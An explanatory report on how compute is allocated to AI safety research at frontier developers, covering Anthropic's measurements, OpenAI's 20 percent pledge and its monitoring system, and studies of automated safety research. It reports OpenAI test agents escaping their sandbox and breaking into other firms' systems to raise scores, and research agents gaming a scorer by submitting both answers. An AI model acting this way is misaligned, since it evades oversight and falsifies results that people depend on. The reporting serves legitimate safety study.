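# Allocating Compute to AI Safety Research, and Deciding What Counts as Safety Work

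## Computing power and how it could steer research

Compute is the processing power used to train, test and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Engineers measure it in chip-hours (one specialised chip working for one hour) or in arithmetic operations. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, need enormous amounts of it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same months of 2025. This is the company's biggest expense, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

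Governments, foundations and AI developers can direct some computing power towards safety research through pledges, subsidies, grants or laws. Safety research is provisionally defined here as research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, or cheaper to build. Supporters of these policies expect safety research to achieve more, or reach results sooner, if it has more chips.

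### What a frontier developer does with its chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified scheme that divides a model's life into development and deployment. During development, engineers choose a design and then train the model, which processes vast amounts of data and adjusts its internal numerical settings, called weights. Training takes more compute than any other step of development. Engineers then refine the model with further, narrower training. During deployment, many copies of the finished model run at once, each answering requests. Running a finished model is called inference.

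Training runs are the best-known use of compute, but AI developers also use it for research experiments, which are smaller trials that test an idea before anyone commits a full training run to it. Much safety research and capabilities research takes this form. Developers also run finished models for paying customers and other outside users, which is called external inference, and for their own staff, who use them to write code and, increasingly, to do research. Safeguard compute is used to monitor or filter what a model does while it runs. For example, a second model might read the first one's output and flag signs of misuse.

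Compute used to run safeguards is easy to confuse with compute used for safety research. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates safety work that needs compute ahead of time, to do the science, from safety work that needs it at runtime, for instance to improve monitoring. If a developer runs a filter on every conversation, it could honestly report a large rise in "compute for safety" just because it served more customers.

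All these uses draw on the same stock of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the company's bill for two half-years, partly from the filing and partly by its own estimate:

| Use of compute at Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $119 million | $640 million |
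| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| All workloads | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

About two thirds of the 2026 total therefore went to training, research and internal use, a category that combines safety research with the company's other research. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. It also states that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it cannot quickly add more. In any given month, chip time used for a safety experiment is therefore unavailable for serving customers or training the next model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in nearly seven dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. That average leaves out the cost of partner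 fees and marketing, and the next chip-hour might earn less, but it gives an idea of what a developer forgoes when it moves chips from customers to research.

### Why policymakers reach for compute

Compute, data and algorithms are the three technical inputs to AI, and all three depend on skilled people. Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen that includes authors at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argue that compute is the input policymakers can most easily control. Chips are physical objects, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. Data, algorithms and trained models are intangible, so anyone can copy them and use them without leaving less for others.

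Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable:

- It is detectable. Large-scale AI work can take thousands of chips in one data centre, drawing large amounts of power.
- It is excludable. The owner of a chip can keep other people off it, which is much harder with an algorithm once it is out.
- It is quantifiable. Developers can measure and report how much processing power they use, and outsiders can verify the figure.
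- Its supply chain is concentrated. A small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits.

These properties can help support safety research in different ways. Because compute is quantifiable, a law or a pledge can state an amount, or a safety share, the fraction of a stated total of compute that goes to safety research. Because it is excludable, a funder can give chip time only to a safety group. But all four properties concern where the chips are, how many there are and who holds them, not what a computation is for. The same thousand chips, drawing the same power, can run an experiment on deceptive behaviour or one on faster training. Sastry and colleagues list workload monitoring as a separate policy mechanism, and it needs privacy-preserving technology that counting chips does not.

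"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" describes how governments and companies could use control over compute to see who is building what, enforce rules, and change how resources are allocated. Allocation here means influencing which AI systems are built, when, and by whom. The paper describes four ways a policymaker could use it: advancing beneficial AI development ahead of other kinds, redistributing AI development within and between countries, changing the overall pace of progress, or pooling resources in a joint megaproject. Governments already do some of this by subsidising compute for users outside the big technology companies. The paper also counts decision-makers at AI companies as policymakers, so by its definition OpenAI was making allocation policy in 2023 when it promised safety researchers 20 percent of the compute it had then secured.

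The co-authors disagree about which mechanisms would be desirable at all, and they warn that small design details could decide whether a policy does good or harm. The risks they list include threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets, concentration of power and evasion of the rules by developers. Any policy that counts chips also becomes less effective as algorithms and hardware improve, because each year a developer can do more with the same number of chips. They concede that their focus on deep learning, the compute-intensive branch of AI behind today's models, biases their analysis towards the conclusion that compute matters.

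### The order in which technologies arrive

The first of those four uses of allocation, advancing beneficial AI ahead of other kinds, draws on the idea of differential technological development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 article on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential. He doubted that anyone could block a feasible and useful technology for ever, but thought people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He advised holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of the others. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics while delaying the development and spread of biological weapons.

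Applied to AI, the idea is that methods for understanding and controlling powerful models should be ready before the models are. Because the relative timing matters, a policy can help by speeding up safety research or by slowing down capabilities research. Moving compute from capabilities research to safety research within a fixed total does both, while granting new chips to safety researchers does only the first.

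That picture holds only if the two kinds of research are separate. Safety work often produces a capability spillover, a by-product gain in general capability, and a large enough spillover could keep the gap from narrowing. Bostrom's vaccine does not make the pathogen more dangerous, but a better method for getting a model to do what its developer intends may well make the model more capable.

### How the question became pressing in 2026

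On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing on cybersecurity tasks had escaped their sealed environment and reached the internet. The agents then broke into the systems of at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their scores. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

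A week later, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Pacing means deliberately moderating how fast developers build more capable models. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the full text. The signatories argue that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They do not ask for a slowdown now or mention compute for safety research.

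In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities: AI systems have begun to help build their successors, and the OpenAI incident showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each developer, that companies in democracies agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek global coordination.

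Amodei also thinks a slowdown would be worth more now than in 2023, when researchers first called for a pause, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger systems. They can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would use the slower pace to put more resources into operational excellence, alignment, testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

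*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) responds to the follow-up essay that Amodei published in November. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI help, and thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, found mixed evidence on whether progress is speeding up. Anthropic's own benchmarking pointed to a faster trend with its recent Mythos models, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

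Slower AI development leaves chips free for other uses. The AI Futures Project sees serving more customers to earn revenue and doing safety research as the two main ones. It suggests requiring developers to devote at least a fixed fraction of their compute to each. IFP proposes a similar policy that uses incentives instead of fixed fractions. Once automated research crosses a risk threshold, the incentives would draw compute and talent away from it and towards wider use of existing AI or research on safety and society's resilience.

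If nobody decides where the freed chips go, capabilities research can absorb them. Lifland's group estimated that delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland suspects that the group's model understates the delay a little, and his group favours stronger limits than Amodei does. But a small effect is plausible, because researchers who cannot start the large run still have plenty of other work for the chips.

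Safety research can get more compute without waiting for pacing. Before the Hugging Face breach, thezvi opposed forcing a slowdown for its own sake but already favoured shifting resources into alignment and safety, arguing that developers underinvest in this work even when judged by their own interests.

### What must hold for the policy to work

Additional compute, whether provided through a law, a grant or a pledge, makes AI safer only if a shortage of compute is holding safety research back. A team with too few skilled people, or with no good idea of what to try next, gains little from a larger allocation. Important advances do not always require more compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with roughly the same amounts of data and compute as they had before. However, the AI Futures Project holds that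 some safety agendas do need compute on a large scale. The number of such agendas may be growing as AI agents take on research tasks, because compute then provides something like labour. IFP cites an Anthropic project in which the company's models far outperformed two human researchers on an open safety problem.

The recipients must also use the compute for safety work that they would not otherwise have done, which economists call additionality. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on safety research and receives a grant of 50 more that it may use only for that purpose. It moves half of its existing safety projects to the granted compute and gives the 50 units this frees up to the team training its next model. The developer has kept to the terms, but the total amount of safety research has not changed. A company that manages its compute as one shared pool can do this without anyone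 intending to cheat.

Finally, a regulator, an auditor, a funder or the company's own management has to be able to tell safety work from other work. The AI Futures Project expects a regulator to find this very difficult. The company knows far more about its projects than any outsider, and most research will probably mix safety and capabilities. A rule that reserves a quarter of a developer's compute for safety research would change little if the developer could comply by relabeling existing work.

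## Measuring how much compute safety work gets now

A policy that aims to raise the compute for safety research needs a baseline measurement of how much that research gets before the policy begins. If a developer reports next year that safety research gets 10 percent of its compute, without a baseline it would be unclear whether the developer had doubled its effort or only changed its accounting. Developers have published several percentages since 2023, but these are based on different totals and count different kinds of work.

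The choice of total can change a figure more than threefold. Take an invented developer that uses 100 units of compute in a month. Serving customers takes 35 units, and the filters and monitors that watch the models take another 5. The other 60 go to research and development (R&D): 30 to one large training run and 30 to experiments, of which 3 are safety research. The developer could truthfully publish any of these figures:

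| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3 percent | Safety research as a share of all compute |
| 5 percent | Safety research as a share of R&D compute |
| 8 percent | Safety research plus safeguard compute, as a share of all compute |
| 10 percent | Safety research as a share of compute for experiments |

To establish a baseline, the developer has to decide which compute to include in the total, then add up those chip-hours over a fixed period. Its staff then assign each computing job to a project and each project to a category, using a rule written beforehand that covers projects with two purposes. The period should be long enough to include both busy and quiet stretches of training, because one large run can raise the total for weeks.

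The developer should also publish the amount of compute, since a share can fall while the amount rises. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent about five times as much on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. If a safety team's compute budget had tripled over that time, its share would still have fallen by about 40%.

Outsiders who cannot see a developer's records sometimes look at its published research instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* does this and finds a marked fall in the safety share of Anthropic's output. Its author concedes that the real share may not have changed, because the capabilities side of the company may just be publishing more of its work. Publications are also a poor guide to compute, because the work behind a safety paper may use almost no chip time or thousands of chips.

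### Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, examines how the company allocated compute during one sample week, 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6 percent of the compute it used for AI R&D went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The R&D total excludes compute for serving customers. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of what counted as safety.

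Some projects advance both safety and capabilities, so the safety share depends on how Anthropic counted them. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company counted compute as capabilities work when it served both equally. Anthropic therefore calls its figures conservative. If another 10 percent of R&D compute served both equally, counting half of it as safety work would raise the share from 6 to 11 percent, and counting all of it would raise the share to 16 percent.

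Anthropic also estimated that safety makes up about 12 percent of the R&D that AI itself carries out, twice the overall figure. If this AI-driven research is part of the same R&D total, it can account for at most about half of that total, because at half it would already contain all the safety compute that Anthropic counted. If it accounted for a quarter, safety would make up about 4 percent of the remaining research. The AI-driven and overall shares may differ because large training runs take up much of the overall total but little of the work that agents do.

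Compute is also an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips. Anthropic acknowledges this, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A developer could employ many safety researchers and still report a low share of compute. The 6 percent figure measures the share of research chip time that went to safety work, which matters for compute policy, but it doesn't measure how seriously a company takes safety.

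The estimate has clear weaknesses as a baseline because Anthropic measured itself, used its own definition and sampled a single week. But it stated the total, the dates and its rule for mixed work, which is more than other developers disclose with their figures. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, and a second measurement under the same rule would be far more informative than the first. It wants other developers to publish comparable data, though it admits no standard method exists yet.

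### Moving a percentage from one total to another

Multiplying the 6 percent by the fraction of all compute that goes to research gives the safety share of all compute. Gan's economic model of how developers allocate compute uses 73 percent for that fraction. On that assumption, the safety share would be 0.06 × 0.73, or about 4.4 percent.

If safety work gets 6 percent of R&D compute, its share of total compute depends on how much of the total goes to R&D. Tom's Hardware estimated that R&D took two thirds in the first half of 2026, which would put safety at about 4 percent of the total. A year earlier, R&D took about 52 percent, which would put safety at 3.1 percent. The safety share of all compute can therefore change with the number of customers, even when the safety share of R&D stays the same. These figures are illustrative, and Anthropic's own split was probably different.

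Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on the research side in that half-year, and 6 percent of that would be roughly $360 million. This estimate assumes that the sample week was typical and that the spending category matches what Anthropic means by AI R&D, neither of which is certain.

The conversion matters to anyone drafting a rule. Suppose a law required a developer in Anthropic's position to give safety research 10 percent of its compute. If the requirement applied to R&D compute, the developer would have to raise safety research's share of that compute from 6 to 10 percent. If it applied to all compute, the share of R&D compute would have to rise to about 15 percent, two and a half times its present level.

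### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents this and other steps as voluntary first moves towards the legislation he proposes, and hopes to formalise them over time. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had no specific security incident or concern in mind. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety.

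Mathur gives the fullest account of the measures in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic is moving pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), pre-training and inference teams. It is now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before adopting a significant new training algorithm, it assesses whether the algorithm is safe and whether people could still monitor the resulting model.

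These are substantial steps for a company whose main American competitors are often only a few months behind or ahead. But they concern people, dates and security, and none can be converted into a share of compute used for safety. More than 100 additional staff could considerably increase demand for safety experiments, or they could spend most of their time on security repairs, which need little compute and which Anthropic may or may not count as safety work.

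The delay could change safety's share of research compute without any change in safety research. Suppose Anthropic planned to use 100 units of compute for research, including 6 for safety and 40 for a training run. If the company postpones the run and lends those 40 units to customers for six weeks, safety research receives 6 of the remaining 60 units, or 10 percent. When the run begins in January, the share drops back to 6 percent. A fair comparison with the July estimate would need to separate large training runs from the rest of R&D, or cover several months.

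In an earlier essay, from September, Amodei made the broader claim that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising the risks of AI. Nobody outside the company can test this claim, because efforts could mean money, staff or compute, and a substantial fraction could be 6 percent or 40 percent.

### OpenAI's reallocation and its monitoring bill

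OpenAI moved compute towards safety in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In remarks that thezvi reproduces, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. In September, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted 5 to 10 percent of compute from training to safety.

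Chen's figure is an increase in safety's share of compute, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent, which is a total share. If safety work had 2 percent of OpenAI's compute before the shift, it would now have 7 to 12 percent. If it had 10 percent, it would now have 15 to 20. The comparison also depends on which compute is being counted. For a company that uses half of its compute for training, 5 to 10 percent of all compute is twice as much as 5 to 10 percent of training compute. Altman mentioned research and monitoring together, so part of the increase may be safeguard compute, which Anthropic's R&D estimate may not include.

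OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute of the work it covers, though the figure varies considerably between workloads. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or fragment of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use more compute and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If a serious breach seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

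OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, in models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It added all tool-using inference with a stronger model, Astra, after tests on 7 August could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not disclose what share of its total compute the monitoring covers. The total compute used for monitoring depends on that share. At 20%, monitoring inference that takes 10 of OpenAI's 100 units would use 2 more units, while monitoring inference that takes 40 would use 8 more.

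People quickly lost track of what the percentage was a share of. The business professor Ethan Mollick described the monitoring as 20 percent of OpenAI's research inference compute, leaving out that the total includes only monitored work. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon joked "superalignment achieved", apparently alluding to the company's promise of 20 percent three years earlier. That promise was for research on controlling future systems, whereas the monitoring is safeguard compute.

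### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and longtime OpenAI researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It called the team its main bet in basic research and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

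Ten months later, in May 2024, OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and Leike resigned two days after him. The company then disbanded the team and assigned its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

A few days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team, who said that OpenAI never set the promised compute aside. They said the team received an ordinary allocation, far below 20 percent, in the company's compute budget, which management reassesses every quarter. Researchers can also request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but the sources said that executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals,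 and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

Five of the sources said the team's access to compute worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had lacked compute from the start. The team still published research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

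No number appeared in print until April 2026, when the New Yorker reported that the Superalignment team had received 1 to 2 percent. The figure came from a profile of Altman based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Together with Leike's public statement and Kahn's six sources, it makes a strong case that the team received a small fraction of what most people thought OpenAI had promised.

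It is harder to settle whether OpenAI broke its promise. In 2024 a group of US senators asked whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it "had secured" to AI safety over a multi-year period. It said the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that it was still upholding the commitment.

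The original announcement partly supports this answer, since it mentioned contributions from many teams. But OpenAI's reply also widened the compute's purpose from aligning superintelligent systems, as announced in 2023, to AI safety a year later, which could include testing current products for misuse. It also changed the time frame from four years to "a multi-year period". The senators had left out the words limiting the commitment to compute already secured, and OpenAI restored them without explaining how much this limit reduced the commitment.

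### What 20 percent could have meant

Even the Superalignment team did not know how much compute to expect. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the amount. The promise could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years with most of the compute coming in the fourth.

To compare these readings, suppose that OpenAI's chips supplied 100 units of compute a year at the time of the pledge and that this doubled every year, reaching 800 units in the fourth. If "compute secured" meant the capacity of the existing chips, safety research would get 20 units every year. If it meant a single stock of 100 units to use over four years, safety research would get 20 units altogether, or 5 a year. Many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI had each year, which the last row of the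 table shows.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in years 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Share of that year's fleet | Units in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5%, 2.5%, 1.3%, 0.6% | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly in year 4 | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 1%, 0.5%, 0.3%, 2.1% | 20 |
| 20 percent of the current fleet | 20, 40, 80, 160 | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 300 |

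The most generous reading gives safety research fifteen times as much compute as the least generous. OpenAI's wording rules out only the most generous reading, because the fleet of 2026 was not "secured to date" in 2023. Under the reading with 5 units a year, safety research would receive just over half a percent of the fleet by the fourth year, and OpenAI would still have kept its promise.

In the first year of the same table, the 1 to 2 percent reported by the New Yorker is one-twentieth to one-tenth of 20 units, or one-fifth to two-fifths of 5 units. It is still consistent with a plan that leaves most of the compute until the end. OpenAI could have given safety research 1 unit a year for three years and then met the whole commitment with about 2 percent of its fleet in the fourth. The four years run until July 2027, so on this reading nobody could have shown in 2024 that the company had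 broken its commitment.

Yearly doubling is an assumption, but developers' compute is clearly growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year before, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. The faster a developer grows, the smaller the share of its compute a fixed promise takes up in later years. If the fleet tripled every year, it would reach 2,700 units in the fourth year, and the promised 20 units would be 0.7 percent of it.

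### What a commitment must state

OpenAI could have made its pledge checkable in a few sentences. For example, it could have promised that at least 5 percent of all the chip-hours it used in each quarter until July 2027 would go to research on aligning superintelligent systems. The research leads would use this compute without further approval, and an outside auditor would publish the totals. The company and its critics could then both work out whether it had complied.

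Measuring safety's share of compute requires first choosing a base, the total from which the percentage is calculated. All compute is the easiest base for an outsider to check. R&D compute better reflects the choice between safety and capabilities, but an auditor has to trust or inspect how the developer separates research from product work. A fixed number of chip-hours needs no base, but it becomes a smaller share of compute as the fleet grows. If a developer chooses a percentage, it should state whether the base grows with the fleet or stays fixed at its size on the day of the promise.

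The period over which a compute commitment is measured determines how long a developer can delay meeting it. OpenAI's four-year total allowed it to put off providing nearly all of the compute. A minimum for each quarter prevents this, but it is awkward for research in which one large experiment may need more chips than the previous three months of work. To allow for such experiments, a developer could carry forward a limited amount of unused compute, which would expire after a year.

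A commitment also needs to define what counts. OpenAI's answer to the senators shows how a commitment's purpose can widen after the number is public. At a minimum, the text should name the areas of research, give a rule for projects that also improve capabilities, and require safeguard compute to be reported separately. It should also state whether compute counts when the developer offers it or when researchers use it. If a team has the right to 20 units but runs jobs on only 12, the total is 20 by the first method and 12 by the second.

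A safety team's compute also depends on who can refuse its requests. The Superalignment team had been publicly promised compute, but still had to request it from the same executives as everyone else, who were also responsible for products. This way of allocating compute has persisted at OpenAI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) describes researchers applying to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that those who did not work on language models often received nothing, or too little to validate their research. Chen rejected the broader claim that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research, and said that such research still took the majority of its compute. He did not say how much of that research was on safety. A commitment can protect a team from this competition by giving it the compute by default and requiring executives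 to give a written reason whenever they take some back.

The last item is who reports the result. The public learned about the refused requests from people who spoke to a journalist anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing employees could lose vested equity if they criticised the company, although Altman said it had never enforced the clause. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators inside the company monitor the measurements it published in September, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

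An auditor may be given access to evidence but not be allowed to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers advance faster. A developer might give the same reason for withholding the number of chip-hours behind its safety share. The commitment should therefore list in advance the figures the auditor may publish.

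## Testing whether more compute brings more safety progress

The Superalignment team's complaints about compute show that its researchers wanted more chips, but not how much they would have achieved with them. Anyone designing a policy needs to know how much doubling safety researchers' chip-hours, for example, would add to their findings or to the safety of models.

Extra compute can help in four ways. Researchers can run experiments on larger models, train more detailed interpretability tools, or run AI agents that do research themselves. Developers can also spend more compute while a finished model runs, either to monitor it or to let it reason longer before answering. The returns vary widely between these uses, so the total amount of safety compute is a poor guide to what it will achieve.

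### Larger experiments, interpretability and safeguards

Safety researchers usually develop methods on small models, because each trial takes little compute, and then hope that the results hold for large ones. Larger experiments show whether they do. In an Anthropic study from April 2026, described below, a training method that had worked well on a model with 4 billion weights improved results by only 0.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4, too little to distinguish from noise. In a second Anthropic study, from August, methods developed on models with 2 to 7 billion weights still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These checks are too few to estimate how much safety progress more compute brings, but they suggest that a safety team without access to large models cannot know which of its findings apply to large models.

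In interpretability, the clearest scaling results concern sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a few features at a time, each of which ideally matches something a person can recognise. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found that the reconstruction error fell smoothly as they spent more compute. Their largest autoencoder, trained on GPT-4's activity, had 16 million features but still missed a lot. When they replaced GPT-4's activity with the reconstruction, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

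More compute reliably makes sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity more faithfully, but this has not been shown to make them more useful for safety. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A method that needs much less compute, which looks for a single direction in the model's activity, did better, and the Google DeepMind team moved its effort to other work.

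Researchers have also measured how robustness, a model's resistance to deliberate attacks, changes with training and inference compute. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were not consistently harder to attack unless developers trained them to resist attacks. Training on examples of attacks helped, but in every model studied, attackers gained more from additional compute than defenders did. The trends suggest that this might eventually reverse for very large models.

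Inference compute looks more promising. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI let two of the company's models reason for longer, without any extra training against attacks. The success rate of many kinds of attack fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, but there were exceptions, particularly where the rules given to the model were open to interpretation. Of the four routes, this one exchanges compute for safety most directly. However, the developer has to spend the compute again on every request, and doing so doesn't add to knowledge of how to build safer models.

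### AI agents as safety researchers

If AI agents can do safety research, compute can make up for a shortage of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026) that alignment has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that co-author Jan Leike's Superalignment team had worked on in 2023.

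In this problem, a strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model's labels, many of which are wrong. It is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method's score is the share it recovers of the gap between the weak model's performance and the performance the strong model would reach if it trained on correct labels. If the weak model judges 60 percent of cases correctly and the strong model would reach 80 percent, a method that brings the strong model to 70 percent scores 0.5.

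Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and costing about $18,000 in compute and model fees. In the invented example, the researchers' method would bring the strong model to 64.6 percent accuracy and the agents' method to 79.4 percent. IFP describes the results as performance improvements of 23 and 97 percent, which is misleading because a method that recovers nearly all of a small gap improves performance only slightly.

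The test suited the agents in several ways. The models were small, with half a billion and 4 billion weights, so each training run took less than two hours. Scoring was automatic, and the agents could submit unlimited attempts, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some agents cheated, for example by submitting both possible answers to a question and keeping the one that raised the score.

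The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. A third brought no clear gain with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, repeats the main result but adds that it did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

Extra agents did not replace human direction. When the researchers assigned each agent a different broad direction, the group improved faster and finished with a higher score. Without these assignments, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without gaming them.

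#### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach from one problem to ten, including deception, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests), sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the facts) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a measure of success). *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had introduced an agent that reduced a few such failures with little human help.

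For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests with fixed scoring rules). The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly reduced general capability.

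The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly persisted when another AI system played an adversarial user in a multi-turn conversation.

All this took very little compute. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, which at half an hour each comes to about 75 chip-hours of training, not counting evaluation. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960. The researchers who took part in the comparison earned $150 an hour.

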